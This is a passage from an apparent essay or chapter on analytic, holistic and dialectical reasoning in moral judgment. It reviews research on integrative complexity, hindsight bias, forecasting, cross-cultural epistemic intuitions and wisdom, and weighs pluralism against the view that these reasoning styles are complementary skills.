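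The score overlaps with dialectical reasoning, since a person must grant that another view has some merit to reach 3. But proposing a compromise without explaining how the two sides' claims are related isn't enough to reach 5. The score describes how someone thinks in a particular situation. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than 30 years of research, distinguishes this from the stable trait of being a complex thinker.

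Tetlock and his colleagues compared four positions. The Buchanan Democrats take their name from James Buchanan, president from 1857 to 1861.

| Position | Slavery in the South | Slavery in new territories | Integrative complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists | End it | Ban it | Lower |
| Free-soil Republicans | Tolerate it | Ban it | Higher |
| Buchanan Democrats | Tolerate it | Permit it | Higher |
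| Advocates of slavery | Defend it | Permit it | Lower |

Tetlock had predicted this pattern. He argued that people make the effort to think in complex ways when two of their values conflict and they care about both to a similar degree. A free-soil Republican might hate slavery but also want to preserve the Union and respect states' constitutional rights. Abolitionists cared far more about freedom than about slaveholders' property, so they had little to weigh.

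The result counts against the view that seeing more sides leads to better moral judgment. The statesmen who saw the most sides were prepared to leave about four million people in slavery, while the abolitionists, who were right by the standard of later consensus, saw fewer.

### What the score leaves out

One reply is that the advocates of slavery also scored low. Supporters of both the best position and the worst reasoned simply, so a voter in 1855 could not have used simplicity of reasoning to tell the two positions apart.

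The score also ignores the content of an argument and measures only its form. The invented statements below show how people with opposite views could get the same score.

| Score | Against slavery | Tolerating slavery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slavery is a crime, and every excuse for it is a lie. | Slavery is lawful, and only fanatics object to it. |
| 3 | Slavery is a crime, though I grant that the South has reason to fear sudden change. | Slavery is lawful, though I respect the conscience of those who hate it. |
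| 5 | Abolition now may bring war, but every delay makes the slaveholders stronger, so waiting makes war likelier too. | A ban would protect free workers but anger the South, and an angry South would leave Congress too weak to protect anyone. |

The abolitionist who scores 5 concedes no more than the one who scores 1. A blunt speech also doesn't prove that the speaker never considered the other side. Frederick Douglass at first agreed with other abolitionists that the Constitution protected slavery, but in 1851 he announced that further study had changed his mind. If he had put his new view in one sentence, a coder who saw only that sentence would have given it a low score.

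The middle positions also combined moral opinions with legal and practical ones. Abraham Lincoln, a free-soil Republican, called slavery wrong but thought Congress had no power to abolish it in the states where it existed. Some of the complexity in speeches like his may concern what the law allowed or what would start a war.

These replies weaken the case against complex reasoning, but a person who values complexity for its own sake may still look for merit in a view that has none. To score 3 or more, a speaker has to treat a second view or consideration as legitimate. If slaveholders had no legitimate claim to own people, a good judge would score low when asked whether slavery was permissible, but could still score high when asked how to end it.

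In 1996, Tetlock and Anthony Tyler found a similar pattern in Winston Churchill's statements from the 1930s. Churchill opposed both the appeasement of Hitler and self-government for India, and he reasoned less complexly than his opponents on both issues. Most people now think he was right about Hitler and wrong about India. In these two archives, which are too few to establish a general rule, simple reasoning accompanied both very good and very bad judgments. Complex reasoning accompanied positions between these extremes on slavery, but a disastrous mistake about Hitler.

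### Surprise and hindsight

It is hard to judge the statesmen of the 1850s fairly because we know what happened next. People who have learned an outcome tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it, a mistake called hindsight bias. In *Cultural Psychology of Surprise* (2000), Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett argued that holistic reasoners are especially prone to it. To someone who believes many interacting factors lie behind every event, almost any outcome will seem to make sense afterward.

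Participants in one study read about a kind, religious seminary student who was late to give a sermon when he came across a man asking for help. Koreans and Americans who did not know the ending both put the probability that he would stop at about 80%. Others learned that he had not stopped, then estimated the probability they would have given without knowing this. In this second group, Americans still said about 80% and were very surprised, while Koreans said about 50% and were not very surprised.

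In another study, some participants read that research had found optimistic people to have better mental health, while others read that realistic people did. The experimenter then pretended to discover a printing error and told them the opposite was true. Koreans were again much less surprised than Americans. Choi and Nisbett worried that people who are never surprised have less reason to look for a better theory.

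Studies have not consistently found the difference in hindsight bias. *A Cross-Cultural Study of Hindsight Bias and Conditional Probabilistic Reasoning* (Yama, Manktelow and colleagues, 2009) tested 379 students in four countries. In one scenario, a student studied hard for an exam, and participants estimated the probability that the student would pass. Some participants already knew that the student had failed, but had to answer as if they didn't. Hindsight bias would lower their estimates.

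| Students | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| French | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| British | 68.9% | 62.4% |
| Japanese | 67.3% | 73.8% |
| Korean | 75.1% | 66.4% |

Only the Korean drop was statistically significant, but the British drop was almost as large, and the Japanese estimates rose. Yama and colleagues also repeated the seminary student experiment and concluded from both experiments that Easterners generally showed more hindsight bias, but the figures in the table hardly support a contrast between East and West. Heine and Lehman (1996) had earlier found in *Hindsight Bias* that Japanese participants were no more biased than Canadians and on one measure were slightly less so.

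Holistic theories may not even explain the lack of surprise. In *Pleasurable Surprises*, Valenzuela, Mellers and Strebel found that East Asians reported less surprise and less pleasure than Westerners at an unexpected gift. They attribute this to people wanting to stay balanced and in control of their emotions, and so deciding the gift was not so unlikely. If so, Koreans might be unsurprised by the seminary student's behavior without having a complicated theory of it.

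Hindsight bias matters in ethics because blame often depends on what a person could have foreseen. Bill, the careful driver, could not have known that a boy would sled under his car. A neighbor with strong hindsight bias might still blame him, feeling that any sensible driver would have expected children on a snowy slope. The neighbor has considered the whole setting, but has included the accident, which Bill did not know would happen.

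### Foxes and hedgehogs

Forecasting provides the best evidence that seeing several sides improves judgment. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over many years. He used a questionnaire to separate "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialties, where they knew enough to explain away any fact that didn't fit their theory. Simple statistical rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue, did better than either group.

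Part of the foxes' advantage might have been mere caution. A common way to score a forecast is to take the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and square it. Lower scores are better. Suppose seven of ten possible events happen:

- A forecaster who was certain of all ten scores 0 on seven and 1 on three, for an average of 0.30.
- A forecaster who said 70% each time averages 0.21.
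- A forecaster who said 50% each time averages 0.25, and so beats the first one without knowing anything.

Tetlock checked for this and found that the foxes were also better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which someone who gives every event a 50% chance cannot do. Hedgehogs made more extreme predictions, which were sometimes spectacularly right when others were hedging, but more often wrong.

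Later work supports the link but suggests it is modest. In a large forecasting tournament, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) measured actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. Among 743 forecasters, its correlation with accuracy was only about .10, compared with about .23 for a test of abstract reasoning and about .49 for how often people updated their forecasts. Questionnaires may be a poor way to measure style. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2022) instead used computers to analyze forecasters' written explanations. The best forecasters showed more "dialectical complexity", meaning that they tolerated clashing perspectives and tried to blend them into a conclusion.

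The best forecasters also made more use of comparison classes. To estimate whether a government will fall within a year, for example, a forecaster can set aside what is special about the country and ask how often governments of its type have fallen in that time. This is decontextualization, so good forecasters seem to combine an analytic habit with a dialectical one. Their dialectical habit also differs from leaving two opposed claims unresolved, because a forecaster has to settle on one number.

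When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, the foxes began to judge too many of them likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. This mistake resembles the one Choi and Nisbett describe, because in both cases people can tell a convincing story about too many outcomes.

We don't know how far this extends to ethics. A forecaster who gives some weight to each side usually limits the damage if one side is wrong, but a statesman who gave some weight to the case for slavery did not reduce the harm to the people enslaved. Good forecasting would still have helped him judge what abolition would cost, and many moral disagreements depend on such predictions.

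### Reading about both sides

Kugler and Coleman tested whether complex thinking helps people who disagree about a moral issue talk to each other. They recruited 88 people at a German university and paired each with someone who held an opposing view on abortion, euthanasia or the punishment of sexual offenders. Each pair had about 20 minutes to discuss the issue and write a statement that both could accept.

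Beforehand, everyone read one of two versions of a text, which contained much the same information. The complex version related opposing views to each other and included questions such as whether a very painful fatal illness violates a person's dignity, and whether letting others decide about one's death does. The simple version gave answers to such questions that favored the reader's own side and presented the other side as a counterargument.

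| Result | 22 pairs who read the complex text | 22 pairs who read the simple texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who wrote a joint statement | 22 | 10 |
| Average quality of the statements, from 1 to 5 | 3.59 | 2.10 |
| Average integrative complexity afterward, from 1 to 7 | 4.20 | 2.47 |

People who had read the complex text also asked more questions. They typically spent about six times as long stating their own views as asking about their partner's, compared with about 25 times as long for those who had read the simple texts.

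The difference in joint statements is large, but complexity may not explain all of it. In the complex condition, both members of a pair read the same text, whereas in the simple condition each read a text that supported their own side. Two people who have just read opposing texts may find it harder to agree, however those texts are written. The complex text also opened with a statement that it is important to consider different perspectives, while the simple texts opened with an instruction to have a clear perspective. Kugler and Coleman acknowledge that their texts may have shaped what people expected of the conversation. Their measure of quality is also partly circular, because statements scored highest if they described the issue in complex terms.

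The experiment still suggests that people can discuss a moral conflict more productively after reading something that takes both sides seriously, but it doesn't show that their statements were more correct. Kugler and Coleman mainly tested whether people produced a joint statement. The politicians who drafted the Compromise of 1850 would have done well on that test, even though their agreement admitted California as a free state and also made it easier for slaveholders to recapture people who had fled north.

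### Giving reasons

Other experiments on moral judgment change how people think before they answer. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) asked some participants to think of reasons to justify their answers to moral dilemmas, and others to trust their gut reactions. If Greene's theory is right, careful thought should make people give more weight to the number of lives saved, not strengthen their emotional aversion to doing harm.

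The usual dilemmas cannot test this well. Someone who agrees to kill one person to save five may care a lot about saving lives, care little about the rule against killing, or just like to act. Ng and colleagues therefore used 12 scenarios in four versions each. In two versions, a moral norm forbids the act because it would cause harm, and in the other two, a norm requires the act because it would prevent harm. The benefits of acting are greater than the costs in one version of each pair. Someone who cares only about consequences will act only when the benefits are greater, while someone who cares only about norms will follow the norm regardless.

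The table combines three experiments with 917 people in the United States and Britain. It shows how many times out of 12, on average, they approved of acting.

| Version | Thought about reasons | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits greater | 4.71 | 4.93 |
| Norm forbids acting, benefits smaller | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Norm requires acting, benefits greater | 10.15 | 9.93 |
| Norm requires acting, benefits smaller | 6.96 | 6.70 |

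In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms. On a scale from 0 to 1, their sensitivity to norms rose from 0.56 to 0.61, while their sensitivity to consequences stayed at 0.26. The increase amounts to about a quarter of one answer out of twelve, and it didn't depend on how long people took. In the third experiment, people who paused to think about their intuitions were no more sensitive to norms than those who just answered.

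So respect for moral norms does not come only from unreflective emotion. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research that used the same method, concludes that sensitivity to both norms and consequences increases with reflection. However, Ng and colleagues note that participants in the reasons group knew they would have to explain some answers, and may have chosen ones that other people would approve of. They also point out that participants could have become more sensitive to norms without thinking of any norm, so the result is not clear evidence that they reasoned by rules.

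It also doesn't show that the answers improved, since nobody knows how sensitive to norms a good judge would be. In other settings, thinking about reasons can make choices worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Those who first analyzed why they liked or disliked the posters made different choices than the other students, and were less happy with them three weeks later. Wilson and colleagues think that people who analyze their reasons give too much weight to features that are easy to put into words. In Ruth's case, "I promised" is easier to put into words than how her nephew's voice sounded on the phone.

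### Leaving out and letting in

Analytic reasoners seem most likely to leave out something that matters and then be too sure of the answer. The Americans who kept inferring a writer's beliefs from an essay, even though the writer had been assigned a side, made this mistake. Hedgehogs similarly trust one idea too far, and there is fairly strong evidence that this harms forecasts. But they are only a rough match for analytic reasoners, because ignoring the particulars of a case and checking how often similar things happen is also analytic, and it improves forecasts. There is little direct evidence about moral questions.

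Holistic reasoners seem more likely to be influenced by irrelevant information. The cross-cultural evidence for this is weak, since the results on hindsight bias conflict. A 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger gives some support from outside cross-cultural research. They asked people to predict students' grades from how much the students studied, and sometimes added irrelevant details. The details made predictions less extreme, as if they had diluted the useful information. The effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions, who also thought in more complex ways.

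The typical mistake in dialectical reasoning is to give a weak claim more weight than it deserves. The statesmen who tolerated slavery are the gravest example. Peng and Nisbett accused their Chinese students of a milder version, although the findings those students read could both have been true. These two examples are little evidence of a general tendency. A fair test would examine many moral disputes whose answers people now agree on, including some where they favor the middle position. In sixteenth-century France, for instance, moderates known as *politiques* wanted Catholics and Protestants to live in peace under one king, and hardly anyone now thinks they were wrong and the zealots on both sides, who wanted only one religion, were right.

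## Several rationalities or one set of complementary skills

A pluralist can agree that the *politiques* had the better answer for sixteenth-century France and still ask by whose standard it was better. Comparing how well two styles of reasoning work requires some measure of success, and pluralists doubt that one measure can fairly rank both. Anyone who wants to match skills to tasks has to answer that objection first.

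### Three kinds of pluralism

In *Cognitive pluralism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich separates three claims that can go by that name.

| Kind of pluralism | What it claims | What it could mean in Mary's case |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | People form and revise beliefs in significantly different ways | Some people look for the party at fault, and others look for what each side has right |
| Normative | Very different ways of reasoning may be equally good | Neither way of thinking about the quarrel is better |
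| Evaluative-concept | Cultures assess reasoning with different concepts | One family's highest praise is "logical", and another family's has no exact translation |

The pluralist view is the normative claim. Relativism is one version, which holds that different systems of reasoning are best for different people. A pluralist can reject relativism and hold that two systems are equally good for everyone, just as two routes to the airport may be equally quick for every driver.

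The normative claim does not follow from the descriptive one. Stich recalls that when social scientists thought they had found exotic ways of reasoning, some became normative pluralists, partly because they did not want to pass judgment on other cultures. Others concluded that the people they were studying were "pre-logical". Since the same findings led to opposite conclusions, each side must have relied on a further premise. The pluralist's argument might run like this:

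1. People in different cultures reason in significantly different ways.
2. Every standard for ranking these ways of reasoning belongs to one of them.
3. One way of reasoning is worse than another only if a standard that belongs to none of them ranks it lower.
4. So none of these ways of reasoning is worse than another.

The psychological evidence supports only the first premise, and the conclusion depends much more on the other two. If those are true, they equally protect a culture that settles every question by reading tea leaves. Stich compares reasoning with grammar. Most of us think one language is as good as another and would advise a newcomer to speak whatever the neighbors speak. But few of us would advise the newcomer to reason as the neighbors do if the neighbors believed whatever they dreamed.

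In his 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich once defended relativism with a better premise, that a system of reasoning is good to the extent that it gets people what they value. Since people value different things and live in different circumstances, different systems may be best for them. But this standard also lets people test their own system, and some systems will fail. For example, a family that wants its daughters to keep visiting may find that its way of handling quarrels drives them away.

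### Whether Bob really knows

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, used cultural differences to attack a common philosophical method. Many philosophers test norms of reasoning against intuitions, or spontaneous judgments about particular cases, as people do in reflective equilibrium. The attack runs roughly as follows:

1. A method that starts from intuitions will support different norms if it starts from sufficiently different intuitions.
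2. Intuitions about knowledge differ between cultures, and between people with more and less education.
3. We have no good reason to favor our own group's intuitions.
4. So the method either supports different norms for different groups or fails to show what norms anyone should follow.

Weinberg and colleagues find it preposterous that white people and people of color, or rich and poor people, should have to follow different norms of reasoning, so they conclude that something is wrong with the method of deriving norms from intuitions. This is a problem for anyone who criticizes dialectical reasoning just because it seems wrong to "us". It doesn't support pluralism, though, because people's intuitions can differ without there being several correct sets of norms.

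Their evidence came mainly from surveys of students at Rutgers University. In one story, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Of the 66 Western students, 17 said he knows, compared with 13 of 23 East Asian students and 14 of 23 with roots in the Indian subcontinent.

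In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he always estimates the temperature correctly, though he is unaware of this. About 32% of Western students and 12% of East Asian students said he knows the temperature. The groups did not differ reliably when scientists sent by the community's elders did the rewiring, or when a meteor changed everyone on an island. Weinberg and colleagues suggest that East Asians care more about whether a community shares or approves of a way of forming beliefs. But only 10 Western students answered the island version, too few to show that the difference had disappeared.

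The result about Bob has not held up. If two of the East Asian students in the original study had answered differently, most of the group would have agreed with the Westerners. Kim and Yuan, in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, put the same question to students at Yale, and 85.4% of 82 East Asians and 86.2% of 58 white students said that Bob only believes it. The East Asians whose first language was English answered much like the other East Asians. Two earlier attempts to repeat the result, one mainly in Britain and one in Canada, had also failed.

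All those surveys were in English. For *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues questioned people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, a man believes his wife is in hospital because he learns that a patient with her name was admitted after a car crash. That patient is a stranger, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. When the choice was between "knows" and "doesn't know", Bengali speakers in India credited people in such stories with knowledge more often than the other groups did. The difference disappeared when the choice was between "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know".

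Machery and colleagues think the Bengali verb *jáná*, the usual translation of "know", does not always separate knowing from believing. If so, the answers to the first question differed because the two words differ in meaning, not because people had different standards for knowledge. They suggest that people everywhere may share a core idea of knowledge, which cultures elaborate in different ways. However, they excluded anyone who thought a character's belief was unjustified in any of the stories, which left 245 of 521 participants. Some of the people excluded may have had different standards.

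Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with three stories about beliefs that were true by luck. The odds that participants would attribute knowledge were 1.86 times as high in ordinary cases as in lucky ones. The effect was small and varied with the story, and over 40% of participants denied knowledge even in the ordinary cases. So luck seems to affect whether people in many places attribute knowledge, but not enough to make everyone agree.

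Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accept that the early results failed to replicate, but they list 100 other studies that found differences between groups. However, the list includes only studies that found a difference, so it can't show how common differences are. Many of the differences are between ages or personalities, not cultures. Many of the studies also concern moral cases, where people who reason in the same way can still reach different verdicts because their values differ.

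Philosophers are the one group on the list that does stand out. In two studies, they judged cases about knowledge very differently from both other academics and the general public. Stich and Machery cite a study of 3,530 people in 19 countries in which the stakes had almost no effect on people's standards for "know". Engel had suggested that everyone's standards rise with the stakes, so that a passerby's word is enough to know that a bank is open on Saturday unless a great deal depends on it. When philosophers appeal to what "we" would say, they may be describing mainly what other philosophers would say.

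### Whether relative rules can bind anyone

Relativists also face an objection that doesn't depend on surveys. Suppose one says that "It is wrong to believe a contradiction" is short for "By our culture's standards, it is wrong to believe a contradiction". Engel takes a dilemma for this view from the philosopher Paul Boghossian:

- If people recognize that their rules hold only relative to their culture, the rules lose their authority, and it is hard to see how anyone could still be following them.
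- If people don't recognize this, they are wrong about what their own judgments mean. Their rules, as they understand them, are then either false or fictions, and neither would have any authority.

The first half of the dilemma needs more argument. British drivers know that keeping left is a local rule and follow it anyway, and a relativist could say that rules of reasoning bind people in the same way. But British and French drivers follow their different rules for the same reason, to avoid collisions. If rules of reasoning also get their authority from a shared purpose, such as having accurate beliefs, we can ask which rules serve that purpose better, and relativists wanted to avoid that question.

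The dilemma also doesn't apply to every pluralist. Someone who thinks two systems are equally good for everyone doesn't have to reinterpret anyone's judgments as being about a culture. The dilemma doesn't clearly apply to Nisbett and his colleagues either. Engel suspects them of relativism, but they deny it and say that each group can benefit from the other's style, which sounds more like the complementarity view.

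Harvey Siegel, a philosopher of education, defends norms of reasoning that hold for everyone. He thinks an argument is good if it makes its conclusion rational to believe, whoever presents it and whether or not it persuades anyone. His best-known objection to relativism is that a relativist who argues for it expects her reasons to count for people with other standards. If they don't, those people have no reason to agree with her. She could reply that she is only using her opponents' standards against them, as Nagarjuna did. That might unsettle her opponents, but it would give nobody a positive reason to become a relativist.

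In *On the Question of Epistemic Norms in Argumentation*, Schwed (2024) replies that Siegel's supposedly universal norms are culturally biased. He argues that history, politics and religion shape all norms, and that Western science undervalues other sources of knowledge, such as what Indigenous peoples learn from their ancestors. He prefers an approach based on Wittgenstein, in which people judge arguments against basic beliefs they take for granted as part of their way of life.

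The origin of a norm does not determine how far it applies. The numerals we use came from India and work equally well elsewhere. Schwed grants that Western norms are not necessarily invalid. His example of ancestral knowledge may not conflict with respect for evidence, since a community's knowledge of which berries are poisonous presumably rests on long experience. Still, he is right that people easily mistake a local habit for a universal norm. Siegel's argument supports the general demand for good reasons, but not more specific rules, such as one that family ties should carry no weight.

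### Defeat without neutral ground

Healy (2013) points out in *Overcoming Incommensurability Through Intercultural Dialogue* that relativism, which attracts some people because it seems respectful, prevents unfair comparisons only by preventing all of them. If Phoebe's daughter can't judge her mother's way of settling quarrels, she can't admire it either. Healy recommends a dialogue in which each side assumes that the other's way of thinking may be as valid as its own, and tries to learn from it. He thinks Winch, whom many people regard as a relativist about Zande witchcraft, also wanted cultures to learn from each other.

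Dialogue may end with both sides still disagreeing. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that one side can nevertheless defeat the other, even if they share no neutral standard. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he described how traditions of inquiry fail by their own standards. His account has roughly four steps:

1. A tradition meets problems that its own members recognize as serious.
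2. Its own methods repeatedly fail to solve them.
3. Members learn to think in the terms of a rival tradition, much as people learn a second language.
4. They find that the rival can solve the problems and can also explain why their own tradition could not.

They then have a reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival is better. One of MacIntyre's examples was Galileo, whose physics solved problems that late medieval scholars could not solve and explained why they had failed.

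Suppose Phoebe's family arranges marriages because it believes parents choose more wisely and that wise choices make marriages last. Over thirty years, many of these marriages fail. The family blames bad luck, then bad matchmakers, but nothing it changes helps. Her daughter's friends say the couples never learned to settle disagreements because their parents always did it for them. If that explanation fits the failures, and couples who chose for themselves do better, Phoebe has a reason to change her mind that doesn't depend on anyone else's values.

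If MacIntyre is right, pluralists can't infer from the lack of neutral ground that two systems are equally good. But his account doesn't guarantee that one will prove better, because the adherents of each may go on solving their own problems for centuries. If Phoebe's family valued arranged marriage mainly as a way of obeying parents, a few more divorces might not trouble them.

MacIntyre's account also assumes that people mind when their beliefs and their experience conflict. A tradition comfortable with every contradiction could fail repeatedly without its members seeing any need to change. This is perhaps the most serious worry about dialectical reasoning that his account raises. It probably doesn't apply to actual Chinese traditions, whose thinkers, like the Mohists, criticized one another for inconsistency. Someone who sees some truth on both sides may even find it easier to take the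 third step and learn a rival's way of thinking.

### Rational and reasonable

People can find two standards of good judgment within their own culture. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) studied how ordinary people distinguish being rational from being reasonable. They analyzed how people described the two qualities and how the words appeared in news reports, soap operas, legal opinions and books. They also ran experiments with economic games. Their participants included North Americans, as well as bankers and street merchants in Pakistan.

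In one of the games, a person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to someone else. In economists' simplest model, a rational person keeps everything. People generally saw rationality similarly, as pursuing one's own goals apart from the social setting. They thought a reasonable person also considers the particular circumstances and what is fair. This contrast resembles the one between analytic and holistic reasoning but is not the same, because a selfish person could pay close attention to context.

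When participants chose representatives for a dispute, they preferred a rational person for their own side and a reasonable person for the other. This makes sense if people expect a rational negotiator to win concessions and a reasonable one to make them. It also suggests that we should be careful about treating either word as pure praise, since we may call other people reasonable partly because it suits us when they give way.

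Grossmann concludes in *The reasonable irrationality principle* that people often favor being reasonable even at the expense of being rational. This is true only if rationality means pursuing self-interest. Someone who shares the money because she cares about fairness can have orderly preferences, like the participants who made consistent compromises about civilians and soldiers. The results therefore don't show two conflicting systems of logic. They count against a simple form of evaluative-concept pluralism, in which each culture has its own single standard, because the same people seem to understand both rationality and reasonableness and use them for different purposes.

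A later study looked for such standards in more places. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (2024), Maksim Rudnev, Grossmann and colleagues asked 2,707 people to think about a hard choice with no clear right answer. The participants compared how themselves and others, such as a scientist, a politician and a teacher, would approach it, and rated how wise each was. Two dimensions explained much of the pattern in every region:

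- Reflective orientation, which includes thinking logically and controlling one's emotions.
- Socio-emotional awareness, which includes caring for others and listening to them.

People rated those who were high on both as the wisest. Wherever they lived, participants seemed to want a wise person to combine abilities that cross-cultural psychologists often assign to different cultures. However, the samples did not represent whole countries, and listening to others is only part of holistic reasoning. The study also does not show whether the qualities people admire lead to good decisions.

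### Wise reasoning about conflicts

Other work by Grossmann's group studies how people reason about conflicts much like Mary's. In *Aging and Wisdom* (2012), Grossmann, Mayumi Karasawa and colleagues interviewed 225 Americans and 186 Japanese people aged 25 to 75. Participants read about disputes between groups, such as islanders divided over whether to let foreign companies drill for oil, and between relatives, friends or spouses. After reading, participants were asked what would happen next and why.

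Coders who did not know the participants' age or nationality scored the answers for features such as considering several perspectives, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, expecting change and looking for compromise. On a scale from 0 to 100, American scores for disputes between groups averaged about 45 at age 25 and 55 at age 75. Japanese scores averaged about 51 at both ages.

The coders scored responses against a list that is close to a definition of dialectical reasoning, so high scores aren't evidence that this style is wise. In an earlier study, professional counselors and wisdom researchers supported the scoring, but they may share the same ideal. The age pattern is more informative, because older Americans scored at least as high as Japanese people of the same age, presumably without adopting a Japanese system of thought. This suggests that the two groups acquire the same skill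 at different times of life, rather than being permanently divided by two rationalities. But the study compared people of different ages and did not follow them over time, so the older Americans may also have scored high because they grew up differently.

Grossmann, Johanna Peetz and colleagues more directly tested the idea of combining skills in *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* (2021). They asked 1,151 people in North America and Britain to reflect on difficult social situations, and measured how abstractly and how concretely they thought about them. Someone who has argued with a friend might think abstractly about what friendship requires, or concretely about what each of them said. Each kind of thought was independently associated with intellectual humility, open-mindedness, perspective-taking and a willingness to compromise. People who switched between the two more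 also scored higher on these qualities.

These are correlations, so people may switch more because they are wiser. People again score higher for compromising, which would have been no virtue in a debate over whether slavery was permissible. But the complementarity view predicts this kind of result. People who thought more abstractly scored higher, whereas we would expect them to score lower if abstract thought interfered with sensitivity to other people's views.

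Three experiments by Grossmann and Ethan Kross, with 693 people in total, give stronger evidence that one skill can help the other. Participants reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship problems than about their own, but the gap disappeared when they took an outsider's view of their own. Eibach and Grossmann, in *Reasonable social cognition*, likewise suggest that people use self-distancing and an "inner dialogue" to judge reasonably. Self-distancing is partly decontextualization, because people set aside the fact that the problem is theirs. In the experiments, setting aside that fact helped them consider other facts, including the other person's point of view.

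### Choosing between the skills

*Culture Changes How We Think About Thinking*, a review of cross-cultural research, recommends that people keep both analytic and dialectical thinking in one "cognitive toolbox". The main objection is that something then has to choose the tool:

1. When the two styles give conflicting answers, a person must decide which to follow.
2. That decision is itself a piece of reasoning in one of the two styles.
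3. The style that makes the decision has authority over the other.
4. So the styles are not partners, because one of them is in charge.

Suppose Ruth discovers that Omar copied two pages of an essay from a website while his father was in hospital. The school's rule is that copied work gets a zero. Reasoning analytically, Ruth would apply the rule to Omar as she would to any other student. Reasoning holistically, she sees a tired and frightened boy who has never done this before. Reasoning dialectically, she thinks the rule and Omar's excuse each have some merit, and considers letting him rewrite the essay for a reduced mark, which she can't do if she gives him a zero.

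One answer is that she should use the style that fits the task. Universities use marks to judge what students can do, so marking calls for a common rule. Helping a student through a family crisis calls for attention to his circumstances. This works well when everyone agrees on the task, but Omar's essay involves both. Buchtel's Canadian students seemed to disagree in the same way, over how social a business decision was. Two teachers who agree on which skill suits which task can still disagree about whether Omar's case is mainly about marking an essay or helping a boy in trouble.

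Ruth could ask what marks are for and what the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose the rule is meant to stop students from passing off other people's work as their own. The illness explains why Omar cheated but doesn't make the two pages his, so he should get no credit for them. Whether he may write two new pages is a separate question, and the purpose of marks doesn't rule it out. Ruth can now settle part of the case by fit to the task, but only after reasoning about the case in some detail.

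Another way to answer the question is to look at results over time. Suppose the school has records of 80 students who copied for the first time. Of the 40 who got a zero, 10 copied again, compared with 4 of the 40 who rewrote their essays. That seems to favor a second chance, unless teachers gave second chances mainly to students they already trusted. The school could check this by comparing students with similar records. It would still have to decide whether copying again is the only result that matters, since honest students may resent a rule that others can break with little penalty.

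Keeping such records is analytic, but it could support holistic judgment. The records might show that teachers who look at each student's circumstances do better than teachers who apply a fixed rule. A critic might say that this still gives analytic reasoning the final authority, but the records couldn't replace the judgment they support. Results can also persuade people on both sides if they agree in advance on what to count. For many moral questions they won't agree on everything, though strict and lenient teachers presumably both want Omar to stop copying.

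The third answer is that a higher skill of judgment chooses which kind of reasoning to use. Aristotle called this skill practical wisdom, and the University of Waterloo's *Folk Theories of Sound Judgement* connects it with what ordinary people mean by good judgment. An experienced teacher may just see that Omar needs a second chance and that another student, who is giving the same excuse for the third time, does not. People can get better at this, but the answer doesn't fully meet the objection. If practical wisdom works by applying rules, analytic reasoning has priority, and if it works by taking in the whole situation, holistic reasoning does. Anyone who says that it is neither still has to explain how it works.

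But the objection's second premise is doubtful, because Ruth doesn't have to make the decision in a single step or a single style. She can start with the rule and then ask whether it still serves its purpose in Omar's situation. If she decides to let him rewrite the essay, she can ask whether she would do the same for a student she disliked. If she wouldn't, she has to look again at what is influencing her. She can use each style to correct the other, and neither always takes priority. This process may not settle every case, and the order in which she asks the questions may affect what she decides.

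Even if one style had the final say, the complementarity view could still be true. It requires that good moral judgment need both skills, but the skills don't have to have equal authority. A hospital receptionist, for example, may decide which patients see a surgeon and which see a physiotherapist, but can't perform the operation. The objection is more damaging to the view that the two styles are both complementary and equal in rank.

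### Telling complementarity from pluralism

People who switch styles could be matching skills to tasks, or they could be moving between two equally good systems, as a bilingual person moves between languages. Evidence of switching alone therefore doesn't favor complementarity over pluralism. Other findings would:

- People from different cultures agree on which style to use once they agree on the facts and on the purpose of the task.
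- People who learn the other style come to see some of their earlier answers as mistakes by their own standards.
- People who use both styles do better than those who use one, on measures that both groups accepted beforehand.

Pluralism would gain support if people who had mastered both styles kept reaching conflicting answers to the same question, with the same facts and purpose, and neither side could find a test that the other had reason to accept. This would not prove pluralism, since one side might be making a mistake that nobody had found.

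The evidence modestly favors the view that these are complementary skills. In Norenzayan and colleagues' experiments, East Asians and European Americans reasoned similarly unless formal and intuitive strategies conflicted. Asian Americans reasoned either like European Americans or somewhere between the two groups. People in both cultures seem to have both strategies and learn which to prefer. But the experiments used problems about categories and logic, and hardly anyone has run a comparable test on moral questions.

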